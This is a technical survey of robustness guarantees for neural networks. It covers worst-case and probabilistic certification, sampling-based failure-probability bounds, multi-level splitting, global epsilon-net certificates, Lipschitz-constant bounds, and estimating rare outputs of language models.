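# Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Neural Networks and the Role of Lipschitz Bounds

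## What worst-case and probabilistic guarantees each claim

Neural networks that classify images, sounds or sensor readings can change their answer when the input changes very slightly. A network is robust if its answer stays the same, and researchers state robustness guarantees in two ways. A worst-case guarantee means that no perturbation in a given set changes the prediction. A probabilistic guarantee allows some perturbations to change the prediction but limits how often this happens when they are drawn from a stated distribution. The two guarantees require different methods of proof, and a network can satisfy either one without the other.

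### Classifiers, margins and perturbations

A classifier takes an input x, a vector of d numbers such as pixel values, and computes a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The margin g(x) is the predicted class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. When the input changes, the margin is still computed for the class predicted originally. The prediction stays the same while the margin is positive, and the margin reaches zero when another class has an equal score.

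The size of a perturbation depends on the norm. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. The two can differ greatly in high dimensions. For example, adding 0.01 to each of 3,072 pixel values gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.55.

An adversarial example is, loosely, a slightly perturbed input that the network gets wrong. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) separated three meanings of "wrong" that papers often leave implicit. The new prediction may differ from the original prediction, from the true label of the original input, or from the true label of the perturbed input, which is usually unknown. Robustness most often means that the prediction does not change, whether or not it is correct.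 A network that misclassifies an image in the same way under every allowed perturbation is therefore robust at that image. Certified accuracy also takes correctness into account, counting only the test inputs that the network classifies correctly and at which a verifier has proven it robust for a given radius.

### The worst case at one input

A classifier is worst-case robust at x with radius r if it makes the same prediction for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r. This is a local property, since it concerns one input and its neighbourhood.

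Testing cannot establish worst-case robustness, because the neighbourhood of an input holds too many points to test them all. Even if an attack finds no adversarial example, one may still exist. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, explain that the share of test inputs that survive an attack is an upper bound on the share that is truly robust, while the share that a verifier can prove robust is a lower bound. They note that in practice a substantial gap often remains between the two. Only the lower bound comes from a sound method, meaning one whose positive answers are always true under its stated assumptions.

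Exact checking would close the gap, but it takes a lot of computation. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, each of which outputs max(0, z) for its incoming value z. Each ReLU therefore either passes its value on or outputs zero. Fixing which of these every unit does makes the network a linear function, and a linear program can then determine whether a violation exists for that combination. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations.

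Katz and colleagues also argued that no shortcut is likely to work in every case. They claimed that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfies given linear constraints while the network's output satisfies others. A robustness check in the ℓ∞ norm has this form, with one query for each rival class. NP-completeness means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but an algorithm that always found one in polynomial time would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows such an algorithm. The proof turns 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is a logic puzzle in which one must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of three literals has at least one that is true. With true as 1 and false as 0, a single ReLU can compute a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ as 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), which equals 1 if any literal is true and 0 otherwise. Requiring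 the values of all n clauses to add up to n then amounts to solving the puzzle.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found two gaps in the original proof. Katz and colleagues had used the violating input as the quickly checkable answer without showing that it can be written down in reasonable length, and the component meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 also allowed other values. Sälzer and Lange repaired both steps, using the on/off pattern of the ReLUs as the checkable answer, and proved a stronger result, that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. They also found that an algorithm can decide the problem in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound.

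NP-completeness describes the hardest instances, and real networks can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLUs, which is tiny by the standards of image classification, and the solver never had to split on more than a fraction of the units. Even so, verification time rose steeply with the radius. At one of the five points they tried, proving robustness took 6 seconds for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for a radius of 0.1.

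### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

Local robustness covers only the inputs that someone has checked. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that, on real-valued inputs, it cannot hold everywhere for any radius r > 0 unless the classifier predicts one class for all inputs. Holding everywhere would require any two points within distance r of each other to receive the same label. If a straight line between two inputs with different labels is divided into steps no longer than r, the label must change during some step, and the two ends of that step violate the requirement.

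Izza and Marques-Silva concluded that efforts to certify robustness are necessarily futile, which seems too strong. Their argument shows that a classifier can't be robust at *every* input, but certified accuracy doesn't require that. Decision boundaries have to lie somewhere, and it is reasonable to hope they lie where real inputs are rare.

The global property can also be weakened without making it trivial. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) lets the classifier abstain and requires only that no two points within the radius of each other receive different classes other than abstention. The classifier then abstains in a band between regions. A model that always abstains also meets this requirement, so accuracy has to be reported alongside it. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires robustness only for inputs that the network classifies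 with confidence above some threshold, and computes the smallest threshold that works. Katz and colleagues compared scores instead of labels, requiring that inputs within a small distance of each other produce outputs that differ by at most a fixed amount. They could prove this only for small networks, because the check needs two copies of the network and covers the whole input space.

### Lipschitz constants

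The Lipschitz property expresses the same idea more neatly by limiting how steep a function can be. A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all pairs of inputs, and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds. A non-constant classifier can satisfy this condition everywhere because its scores can change gradually, but it can't satisfy equality of labels everywhere because its labels have to jump.

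The global constant covers all pairs of inputs, while a local constant covers only the pairs within some region, such as the ball of radius r around x. A local constant is never larger than the global one and may be far smaller. However, Leino and colleagues stress that a verifier has to compute a local constant for every new input, whereas it can use one global bound, computed in advance, for all inputs.

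Either constant can be used with the margin to compute a worst-case radius. If L bounds how fast the margin g(x) can change, a perturbation of length r lowers it by at most L·r, so the prediction cannot change when g(x) > L·r. With a margin of 1.0 and L = 2, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 changes the prediction. Overestimating L shrinks the radius but keeps the guarantee valid.

### Robustness as a probability

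Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a number. Fix an input x and a distribution of perturbations z. The failure probability is

p = P( prediction at x + z ≠ prediction at x ),

and the local probabilistic robustness at x is 1 − p. The distribution might be uniform over a ball of radius r, or Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. It is part of the claim: a value of p without its distribution has no meaning.

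Suppose a network classifies a 32 × 32 colour image with a margin of 1.0. The image has three colour values per pixel, so it has d = 3,072 coordinates, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 is added to every coordinate, ignoring the clipping of values that leave the range. The expected squared length of the noise is dσ² = 30.72, so its typical length is σ√d, about 5.5. The standard deviation of the length is about 0.07, and almost every draw falls between 5.3 and 5.8. The largest change to any one coordinate is typically a little under 0.4. The noise moves the image by only about 0.1 along any single direction fixed in advance.

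Webb and colleagues equate p = 0 with the classical case of a formally verified network. This is correct for uniform noise in a ball, ties aside. The scores of such networks are continuous, so if another class has the strictly highest score at one point in the ball, it also does in a small region around that point, and that region has positive probability. Gaussian noise gives positive probability to every region of the input space, so p is above zero for any network that gives another class the strictly highest score at some input. The only useful claim under Gaussian noise is therefore that p lies below some tolerance.

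Computing p exactly is also hard. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows that counting the inputs that violate a safety property is #P-complete. #P-completeness is the counting counterpart of NP-completeness, and counting violations is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, since an exact count also settles that question. Accepting an estimate of p or a bound on it makes the probabilistic question tractable.

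Local probabilistic robustness still describes only one input. Averaging it over inputs gives a figure for the whole network, which Wang and colleagues called total statistical robustness. They defined it as the probability that the network's prediction for a randomly drawn and perturbed input differs from the true label. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) restates it as the average probability that the prediction stays the same after perturbation. A network that gives every input the same answer scores perfectly on Zhao's version, and Wang and colleagues used the true label partly to exclude such networks.

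An average failure probability also doesn't show how failures are distributed across inputs. An average of 0.01% could mean that the network fails on one noise draw in 10,000 at every input, or that it fails on every draw at one input in 10,000 and never elsewhere. The difference matters to anyone who depends on an input where the network always fails.

### Three meanings of 99.99%

The randomness in a probabilistic guarantee can come from up to three sources: the perturbation, the choice of input, and the samples the verifier draws. The meaning of a figure such as 99.99% depends on which source it refers to.

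- Over perturbations: for this particular image, 99.99% of noise draws leave the prediction unchanged, so p = 0.0001.
- Over inputs: 99.99% of the images that the system meets have the stated property, for instance worst-case robustness at radius 0.5.
- Over the verifier's samples: if one repeated the whole verification with fresh random samples, the bound that it produced would be true at least 99.99% of the time.

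The last figure, the confidence level 1 − δ, describes the reliability of the evidence, not the network itself. For example, a verifier can show with 99.99% confidence that p is below 20%, but this is still a weak guarantee about the network. More samples can raise the confidence or tighten the bound, but they do not change p.

The levels can also be nested in one statement, such as "with 99.9% confidence, at least 95% of inputs have a failure probability of at most 0.01%." Mu and Lim complain that each level of probability in such a statement adds a tolerance that needs its own justification. They propose a single quantity based on the law of total expectation and assessed by a hypothesis test. A single number is easier to compare between models, but any average over inputs has the difficulty just described. The nested statement is clumsier but probably better for a safety argument, because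 it ties each figure to its own source of randomness.

### When the worst case is the wrong question

In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) make the plainest case for moving away from worst-case guarantees. They argue that when nobody is trying to fool the network, local worst-case robustness is too strong, because the points near an input are not equally likely and a failure at a highly improbable one may be acceptable. It is also too weak, because it gives no assurance about inputs that nobody selected for checking. Global robustness covers those inputs but is an even stricter requirement. They propose probabilistic Lipschitzness, which requires the Lipschitz inequality to hold with high probability for random pairs of nearby inputs.

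A short companion paper, *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, adds that learning algorithms are random, so a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly over its entire input space, and a probabilistic property is the natural thing to check. Webb and colleagues reach a similar position from engineering practice, because most applications tolerate some risk and a manufacturer deciding whether to release a vehicle needs to know how often the classifier fails.

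Wang and colleagues give an example in which choosing a model by worst-case robustness leads to the wrong choice. Two networks diagnose disease from medical scans, and differences between hospitals' equipment add random noise to the images. The first network is worst-case robust on 80% of test images, but noise often causes errors on the other 20%. The second withstands 95% of random perturbations overall but is worst-case robust on far fewer images. If noise is the main risk, the second may well misdiagnose fewer patients.

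An attacker searches for a perturbation that works instead of sampling from the noise distribution, so the rarity of such perturbations under random noise is no protection. In the running example, suppose the margin of 1.0 falls by one unit for each unit of distance in one direction and depends on nothing else. An attacker needs only a step of length 1.0 in that direction, less than a fifth of the length of ordinary noise. Random noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in that direction, so it would have to deviate by ten standard deviations to do the same damage, which almost never happens.

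Mangal and colleagues allow that worst-case robustness may make sense under certain threat models, and Wang and colleagues write that their framework "is not a replacement for adversarial risk". Zhao similarly assigns worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to benign use. The method of proof does not determine which kind of guarantee it gives. Randomized smoothing, for example, adds random noise to the input but certifies a worst-case radius.

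Worst-case robustness does not guarantee robustness to random noise. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) reports that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how often natural perturbations flip a network's predictions, and found that networks robust to adversarial examples are not necessarily robust to these perturbations. One reason to expect this is that random noise can be larger than the certified radius. Leino and colleagues certified networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, which they describe as large. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 in each pixel has a typical length of 2.8 on such an image, so nearly every draw falls outside that radius.

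## Estimating failure probability by sampling

The simplest way to estimate the failure probability p at an input, plain Monte Carlo, is to draw perturbations from the stated distribution, run the network on each one and count how often the prediction changes. The share of runs that fail is an unbiased estimate of p, and the count also gives an upper bound on p at a chosen confidence level. The method needs many runs when failures are rare.

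### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a tester runs the network on n independent perturbations and none of them changes the prediction. If the true failure probability were p or more, the chance of such a clean result would be at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Requiring this chance to be no larger than δ gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / p.

After ln(1/δ)/p runs without a failure, the tester can state with confidence 1 − δ that the failure probability is below p. For δ = 0.001, ln(1/δ) is about 6.9, so a bound of 10⁻⁴ takes about 69,000 runs and a bound of 10⁻⁶ takes about 6.9 million.

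The number of runs needed grows with 1/p but only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so lowering p requires many more additional runs than lowering δ by the same factor. Lowering δ from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of runs. This helps a tester who wants bounds for 1,000 images at once. If the total δ is 0.001 and each image is allowed a thousandth of it, all 1,000 bounds hold together with 99.9% confidence. For a bound of 10⁻⁴, this takes about 138,000 runs per image instead of 69,000.

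The required number of runs doesn't depend on the input dimension d or the size of the network, because the derivation uses only the probability that a run fails. So a small image with 3,072 coordinates and a photograph with 150,000 need the same number of runs. A larger network makes each run slower, but unlike an exact verifier, the tester doesn't have to analyze which ReLUs are on or off.

The rule assumes that the draws are independent, that they come from the distribution named in the claim, and that the tester fixed n in advance. A tester who retrains the network after a failure needs new perturbations, because retraining may have fitted the network to the old ones.

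### When some runs fail

A test with a few failures can still give a useful bound on the failure probability p. The number of failures in n runs has a binomial distribution, so if k runs fail, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ. This is called the exact binomial bound, or the Clopper–Pearson bound. With k = 0 it reduces to the zero-failure rule.

Hoeffding's and Chernoff's inequalities give simpler but looser bounds. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the absolute error, the observed share of failures falls short of p by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). By a common form of Chernoff's inequality, which limits the relative error, the share is at most (1 − η)p with probability at most e^(−η²np/2). The upper bounds below are for 100,000 runs and δ = 0.001.

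| Method | No failures | Ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 0.000069 | 0.00024 |
| Chernoff | 0.00014 | 0.00031 |
| Hoeffding | 0.0059 | 0.0060 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound for rare failures because it allows for as much random variation as at p = 0.5, far more than rare events have. Proving a bound of 10⁻⁴ from runs with no failures would take about 345 million runs with Hoeffding, 138,000 with this form of Chernoff and 69,000 with the exact method. A computer finds the exact bound almost instantly, so there is little reason to use anything else for a single test of fixed length.

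The inequalities are more useful in proofs and in tests that may stop early. Zhao lists 15 papers that estimate probabilistic robustness. Some use an adaptive version of Hoeffding's inequality, which remains valid when the tester decides during the test when to stop. He also notes that no common benchmark exists for comparing such estimators.

Estimating the failure probability p accurately takes more runs than bounding it. Reducing the standard error to 10% of p takes about 100/p runs, or 100 million when p is 10⁻⁶.

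### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Multi-level splitting, which Kahn and Harris introduced in 1951 to study particle transmission, replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones. Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. In terms of the margin g, which is positive until the prediction changes, they choose decreasing levels m₁ > m₂ > … > 0 and write

p = P(g ≤ m₁) × P(g ≤ m₂ | g ≤ m₁) × … × P(g ≤ 0 | g ≤ the last positive level).

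If each factor is about 0.1, a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ takes six factors, and a moderate number of samples can estimate each of them. The algorithm chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N perturbations and compute the margin after each one.
2. Set the next level so that a tenth of the perturbations lie at or below it. If a tenth have already reached zero, set the level to zero. Record the share at or below the level as the next factor.
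3. Discard the perturbations above the level and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Change each copy by M small random moves, so that the copies spread out. A Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts or rejects each move in a way that preserves the original noise distribution, and it rejects any move that lifts the margin back above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level is zero, then multiply the factors.

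If no perturbation can change the prediction, the level never reaches zero, so the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running product falls below a chosen threshold and return an estimate of zero.

They tested the method on CollisionDetection, a benchmark with a small six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the benchmark's 500 properties can fail. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, splitting found violations of all 172 and returned zero for the other 328. Plain Monte Carlo with 10 billion samples missed eight of the 172. By the zero-failure rule, those eight probably have failure probabilities below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

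Splitting doesn't always take fewer network evaluations than the zero-failure rule, though. With these settings, each level uses N × M = 10 million evaluations, so six levels use about 60 million, while the zero-failure rule needs only 6.9 million clean runs to bound p by 10⁻⁶. Splitting has the advantage at much smaller probabilities, such as 10⁻¹², where it needs about 120 million evaluations and the zero-failure rule needs 6.9 trillion.

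The input dimension matters again, because the random moves in step 4 have to explore the input space. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour images with about four times as many coordinates as MNIST digits, and Webb and colleagues needed more moves per level there to reach similar accuracy. They also ran the method on a network with about two million parameters. Each estimate took five to fifteen minutes and agreed with plain Monte Carlo wherever failures were common enough to compare the two.

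In another experiment, they tracked a digit classifier during training with a certified defence, which trains the network to withstand every ℓ∞ perturbation up to a given radius. They increased the radius to 0.1 during training. The failure probability fell for perturbations of size 0.2, but for size 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the data. A yes-or-no verifier that could only return "not certified" at 0.3 would not have shown this change.

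### The last particle

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turned splitting into a hypothesis test. The algorithm keeps N perturbations, called particles, and at each step removes only the one with the largest margin, the furthest from failure. It replaces that particle with a copy of another and applies t random moves to the copy, rejecting any move that raises the margin to the removed particle's level or above. Each removal multiplies the estimated probability by 1 − 1/N.

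If every replacement were an independent draw from the noise below the current level, the number of removals before all the particles fail would follow a Poisson distribution with mean N·ln(1/p), so a smaller p means more removals. The user chooses a critical probability, and the test certifies the network if some particles have still not failed after a set number of removals. That number is chosen so that a network with a failure probability above the critical value would pass with probability at most δ. With two particles, a critical probability of 10⁻³⁰ and δ = 0.01, the required number is 167. At 40 moves per removal, this takes about 6,700 network evaluations, compared with 4.6 × 10³⁰ for the zero-failure rule.

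This saving depends heavily on the quality of the replacements. The test's error rate holds only in the limit of many moves per replacement, but Tit and colleagues used 20 to 40. They compared their test with a complete verifier on 225 cases from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The test certified all 107 cases that the verifier certified, but also nine that the verifier rejected.

Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to a critical probability that was still too high, although they had set it to 10⁻⁵⁰. This seems unlikely, because the networks have only five inputs, and under a uniform distribution a failure region with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ would be about the size of a box whose sides are 10⁻¹⁰ of each input's range. It seems more plausible that two particles, both moving towards smaller margins, missed a failure region elsewhere. Ten repeated runs gave identical decisions,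 but they would also do so if the sampler missed the same region every time.

On MNIST, the test certified 99% of images for uniform noise within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.015 and 85% at 0.1. A sound but incomplete verifier certified 82% and 22% against every perturbation within the same radii. Some of the difference comes from the verifier's loose bounds and some from images whose adversarial examples are too rare to turn up in random sampling. The test also ran on ResNet50, a large image classifier, with about 1,500 evaluations per image at a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵. In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, Tit, Furon and Rousset later used the network's gradients to guide the sampling instead of treating the network as a black box.

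The outputs of splitting differ in how much they prove:

- A violation is proof. Anyone can run the network on the perturbed input and confirm that the prediction changes.
- A positive value of p is an estimate. It is unbiased if the sampling at each level is perfect and the margin has a continuous distribution, but finite chains of random moves are not perfect.
- A result of zero is also an estimate. It means that the algorithm's running product fell below the threshold, and the true p could be larger if the sampler missed a failure region.
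- A certificate from the last-particle test has a stated error rate, but only under the assumption of ideal replacements.

Plain Monte Carlo needs no such assumption, so its upper bound is guaranteed at confidence 1 − δ. It is probably the better choice for failure probabilities around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ when the result has to support a safety claim.

### From one input to the input distribution

The same counting argument also applies to inputs. A tester can draw inputs from the distribution the system will encounter in use and check whether each one has some property, such as worst-case robustness at radius r. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) extends this so that one sample of inputs supports statements about many radii at once.

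The method calls a local robustness oracle, which is any procedure that returns the distance from an input to the nearest point with a different prediction. A formal verifier can serve as the oracle, as can a Lipschitz bound combined with the margin. The method also records the network's prediction confidence, the probability that the network assigns to its predicted class, which is unrelated to the confidence level 1 − δ.

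Each sampled input is a point in a plane whose axes are robustness radius and prediction confidence. For a chosen radius r and confidence threshold κ, a counterexample is an input with a radius below r and a prediction confidence of at least κ, so all counterexamples lie in one corner of the plane. If the tester fixes r and κ before sampling, the zero-failure rule applies directly. For a failure probability bound of 0.01 and δ = 0.01, about 460 sampled inputs without a counterexample are enough.

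A tester who chooses r and κ after seeing the data needs a stronger result, because an empty corner region is easy to find in any sample. The sample must contain a point from every corner region whose probability is at least 0.01. A set of points with this property is called an ε-net, where ε is the probability threshold, here 0.01.

The number of random points needed for an ε-net depends on how flexible the regions are. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of points from which the regions can pick out every subset. Corner regions can pick out every subset of two points if one point has both the larger radius and the larger prediction confidence. They can't do this for three points, because any corner that contains both the point with the largest radius and the point with the lowest prediction confidence must also contain the remaining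 point. The VC dimension is therefore 2, whatever the input dimension, the number of classes or the size of the network.

For VC dimension 2, Blohm and colleagues show that s random inputs form an ε-net with confidence 1 − δ if

s ≥ (2 / (ε ln 2)) · [ ln(1/δ) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8)) ].

Since s appears on both sides, one solves this numerically. For ε = δ = 0.01, s is about 6,800, roughly 15 times the sample size needed for a single fixed pair. In return, the tester can read off every pair (r, κ) from the same sample.

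An empty corner gives an upper bound on a joint probability: the chance that a random input is both confidently classified and insufficiently robust is below ε. Users more often want a conditional probability, namely the chance that a prediction lacks robustness given that it is confident. This equals the joint probability divided by the probability of a confident prediction, so an upper bound on it needs a *lower* bound on the denominator. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two directions, but the propositions have them right.)

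Blohm and colleagues use the same sample to obtain a lower bound on the share of inputs that reach each level of prediction confidence. If at least a share q of inputs are confident, the probability of failure for a confident input is below ε/q. With ε = 0.01 and q = 0.5, it is below 0.02. Splitting δ equally between the two bounds raises the sample size from about 6,800 to about 7,000. The method gives no conditional bound for confidence thresholds that too few sampled inputs reach.

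### How well the global certificates hold

Blohm and colleagues ran 230 experiments on 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the largest with about 9.5 million parameters. They used one sample to construct the bounds and checked them on 10,000 separate test images. The test images were consistent with the bounds in 211 of the 230 experiments. Blohm and colleagues suggest that most of the other 19 came from a few unrepresentative data splits. Without those splits, five of the remaining 180 experiments were inconsistent, or 2.8%, where δ was 1%. The explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the results.

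The sampling is a weak point. Some experiments needed 989,534 inputs, but each data split held only 10,000 to 12,000 images, so the researchers reused each image about 80 to 100 times with fresh Gaussian noise. The resulting inputs are independent draws from a distribution of noisy copies of those images, which differs from the distribution of new images.

A theorem in the paper shows that if the two distributions differ in total variation by Λ, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than Λ, the conditional bound grows from ε/q to (ε + Λ)/(q − Λ). These experiments used ε = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, for a bound of 1%. A difference of 0.001 raises the bound to about 12%, and a difference of 0.005 raises it above 100%, which makes it vacuous. The good empirical results are therefore more informative about these datasets than the theorem is.

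The certificate's meaning depends on the oracle. For the large networks, Blohm and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps in the direction that most damages the prediction and reports the distance at which the prediction first changes. A closer counterexample may exist, so this distance is an upper bound on the true radius. The ε-net argument still works, but it proves only that PGD rarely succeeds within distance r on a random input. A stronger attack might succeed more often, and the certificate does not bound its success rate.

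A sound verifier may report a radius that is too small, but never one that is too large. Every input that truly lacks robustness therefore still counts as a counterexample, and the bound carries over to true worst-case robustness. Of the 230 runs, 80 used such a verifier, auto_LiRPA, with a looser ε of 0.0025 because each check was slower. A run on a convolutional network with 1.7 million parameters took about four hours.

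Mu and Lim avoid the oracle by proposing a single quantity, tower robustness, based on the average failure probability over all inputs. This average equals the chance of failure for one random input with one random perturbation, so each trial is a single run of the network and an exact binomial test applies to the whole sample. About 460 trials without a failure show, with 99% confidence, that the average failure probability is below 0.01.

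They argue that exact statistics avoid the risk that an approximation will overstate robustness. They also warn against ranking models by the share of inputs that survive an attack, since a model may have been adversarially trained against that attack. The same warning applies to a global certificate that uses a PGD oracle.

The single average gives less information about individual inputs, but it still limits how many can have a high failure probability. By Markov's inequality, if the average failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴, then at most 1% of inputs can have a failure probability of 0.01 or more. The average gives no information about worst-case perturbations, which Blohm and colleagues measure when they have a sound oracle. The averaging test, which takes less computation, seems the natural choice for random noise, and the ε-net method for cases where an attacker may choose the perturbation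 but not the input.

### Rare outputs of language models

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Some outputs may be so rare that no practical test would produce them, yet appear when millions of people use the model. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in small models with one, two or four layers. They drew random inputs from eight simple distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, and estimated how often a given token would receive the highest score.

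To get reference probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) per distribution, then picked target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The reference values are rough near 10⁻⁹, where a token appears only about four times and the standard error is about half the value. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs. If none of these produced the target, the zero-failure rule would give an upper bound of about 10⁻⁴ at 99.9% confidence, which is above the probability of every chosen token and so cannot distinguish between them.

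The first approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes failures more likely, then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes an input 1,000 times more likely, each occurrence of that input counts as a thousandth of a sample. The estimate is unbiased, but it is zero if none of the sampled inputs triggers a failure.

Wu and Hilton's second approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find an input that produces the target token. One version records the model's internal activations just before the final scores, splits each into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, and combines every first part with every remainder. This turns n real activations into n² synthetic ones, enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁹. It assumes the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was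 more accurate overall, and that both approaches did better than plain sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) criticises both the independence assumption and the way Wu and Hilton scored the methods. The splitting procedure only makes the parts uncorrelated, so they can still depend on each other in the tails, which matter most. The scoring adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice.

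Applying multi-level splitting to the activations gave lower bias than the older synthetic-combination method. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate, an error a safety auditor might well prefer.

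In image classification, splitting's one firm guarantee was that any violation it found was an actual input that anyone could check. The new method loses this guarantee because it samples activations from a fitted distribution rather than inputs, and a sampled activation may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that their estimate is unbiased only to the extent that the fitted distribution matches the real one.

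For models in public use, the concern is usually a harmful response rather than a single token, and users send far more queries after release than any test includes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assign each query an elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces a given behaviour. They found that the largest such probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries. They used this to forecast how behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis would emerge across up to three orders of magnitude more queries than they had tested.

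Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that this requires access to the distribution of queries after release and an estimate of the probability of harm for each test query. Jones and colleagues estimated that probability by sampling many responses. The newer work needs fewer samples because it uses importance sampling, drawing responses from a version of the model steered towards harmful ones.

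None of these forecasts is a statistical bound like the one the zero-failure rule gives. But that bound is too loose for use on a much larger scale. After n queries without a failure, the rule guarantees with 99.9% confidence only that p is below 6.9/n, which still allows up to 6,900 expected failures over 1,000n queries. Jones and colleagues can draw stronger conclusions because they assume that the trend in the largest probabilities continues beyond the tested range, and only later data can check that assumption.

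## Computing an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant

Random sampling gives no information about a failure region that no sample reached. An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L covers every perturbation, including those an attacker would search for, and a verifier can compute it without running the network on random perturbations. However, the bound is often far above the true constant, which shrinks the certified radius by the same factor. Tighter bounds take more computation, and for large networks, controlling L during training has proved easier than measuring it afterwards.

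### The certified radius

The radius g(x)/L applies when L bounds the margin itself. Most methods instead bound the constant of the whole score vector, which adds a factor of √2. Suppose a perturbation of Euclidean length r raises the predicted class's score by a and a rival's score by b. The Lipschitz condition gives √(a² + b²) ≤ L·r. The margin over that rival falls by b − a, which is at most √2 · √(a² + b²). The prediction therefore cannot change if

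r < g(x) / (√2 · L).

With a margin of 1.0 and L = 2, this radius is 0.35. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama built a training method on this rule in 2018. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for other norms. For the ℓ∞ norm the factor is 2, because the two scores can each move by L·r in opposite directions.

The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to L. Dividing every score by L makes any network 1-Lipschitz, but it also divides the margin by L, so the radius stays the same. A large margin alone is not evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of an ordinary image classifier, ResNet-56, around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so any valid Lipschitz constant for it must be at least about 146. At the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about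 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

Hein and Andriushchenko published a local form of the rule in 2017. For each rival class, they divide the difference between the predicted class's score and the rival's by the largest gradient norm of that difference within a ball of radius R around x. The certified radius is the smallest of these ratios, capped at R because the gradient bound covers only points inside the ball. This form avoids the factor of √2 and excludes steep regions far from x, but it needs a new computation for every input.

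### Why nobody computes the exact constant

In a ReLU network with ℓ hidden layers and weight matrices W₀ to W_ℓ, the matrix of slopes at an input, called the Jacobian, is a product:

J(x) = W_ℓ D_ℓ W_(ℓ−1) D_(ℓ−1) … D₁ W₀.

Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every ReLU that is off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of this product over the on/off patterns that inputs can produce. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, note that taking the largest norm over all patterns gives an upper bound, since no input may produce some of them, but n ReLUs have 2ⁿ patterns.

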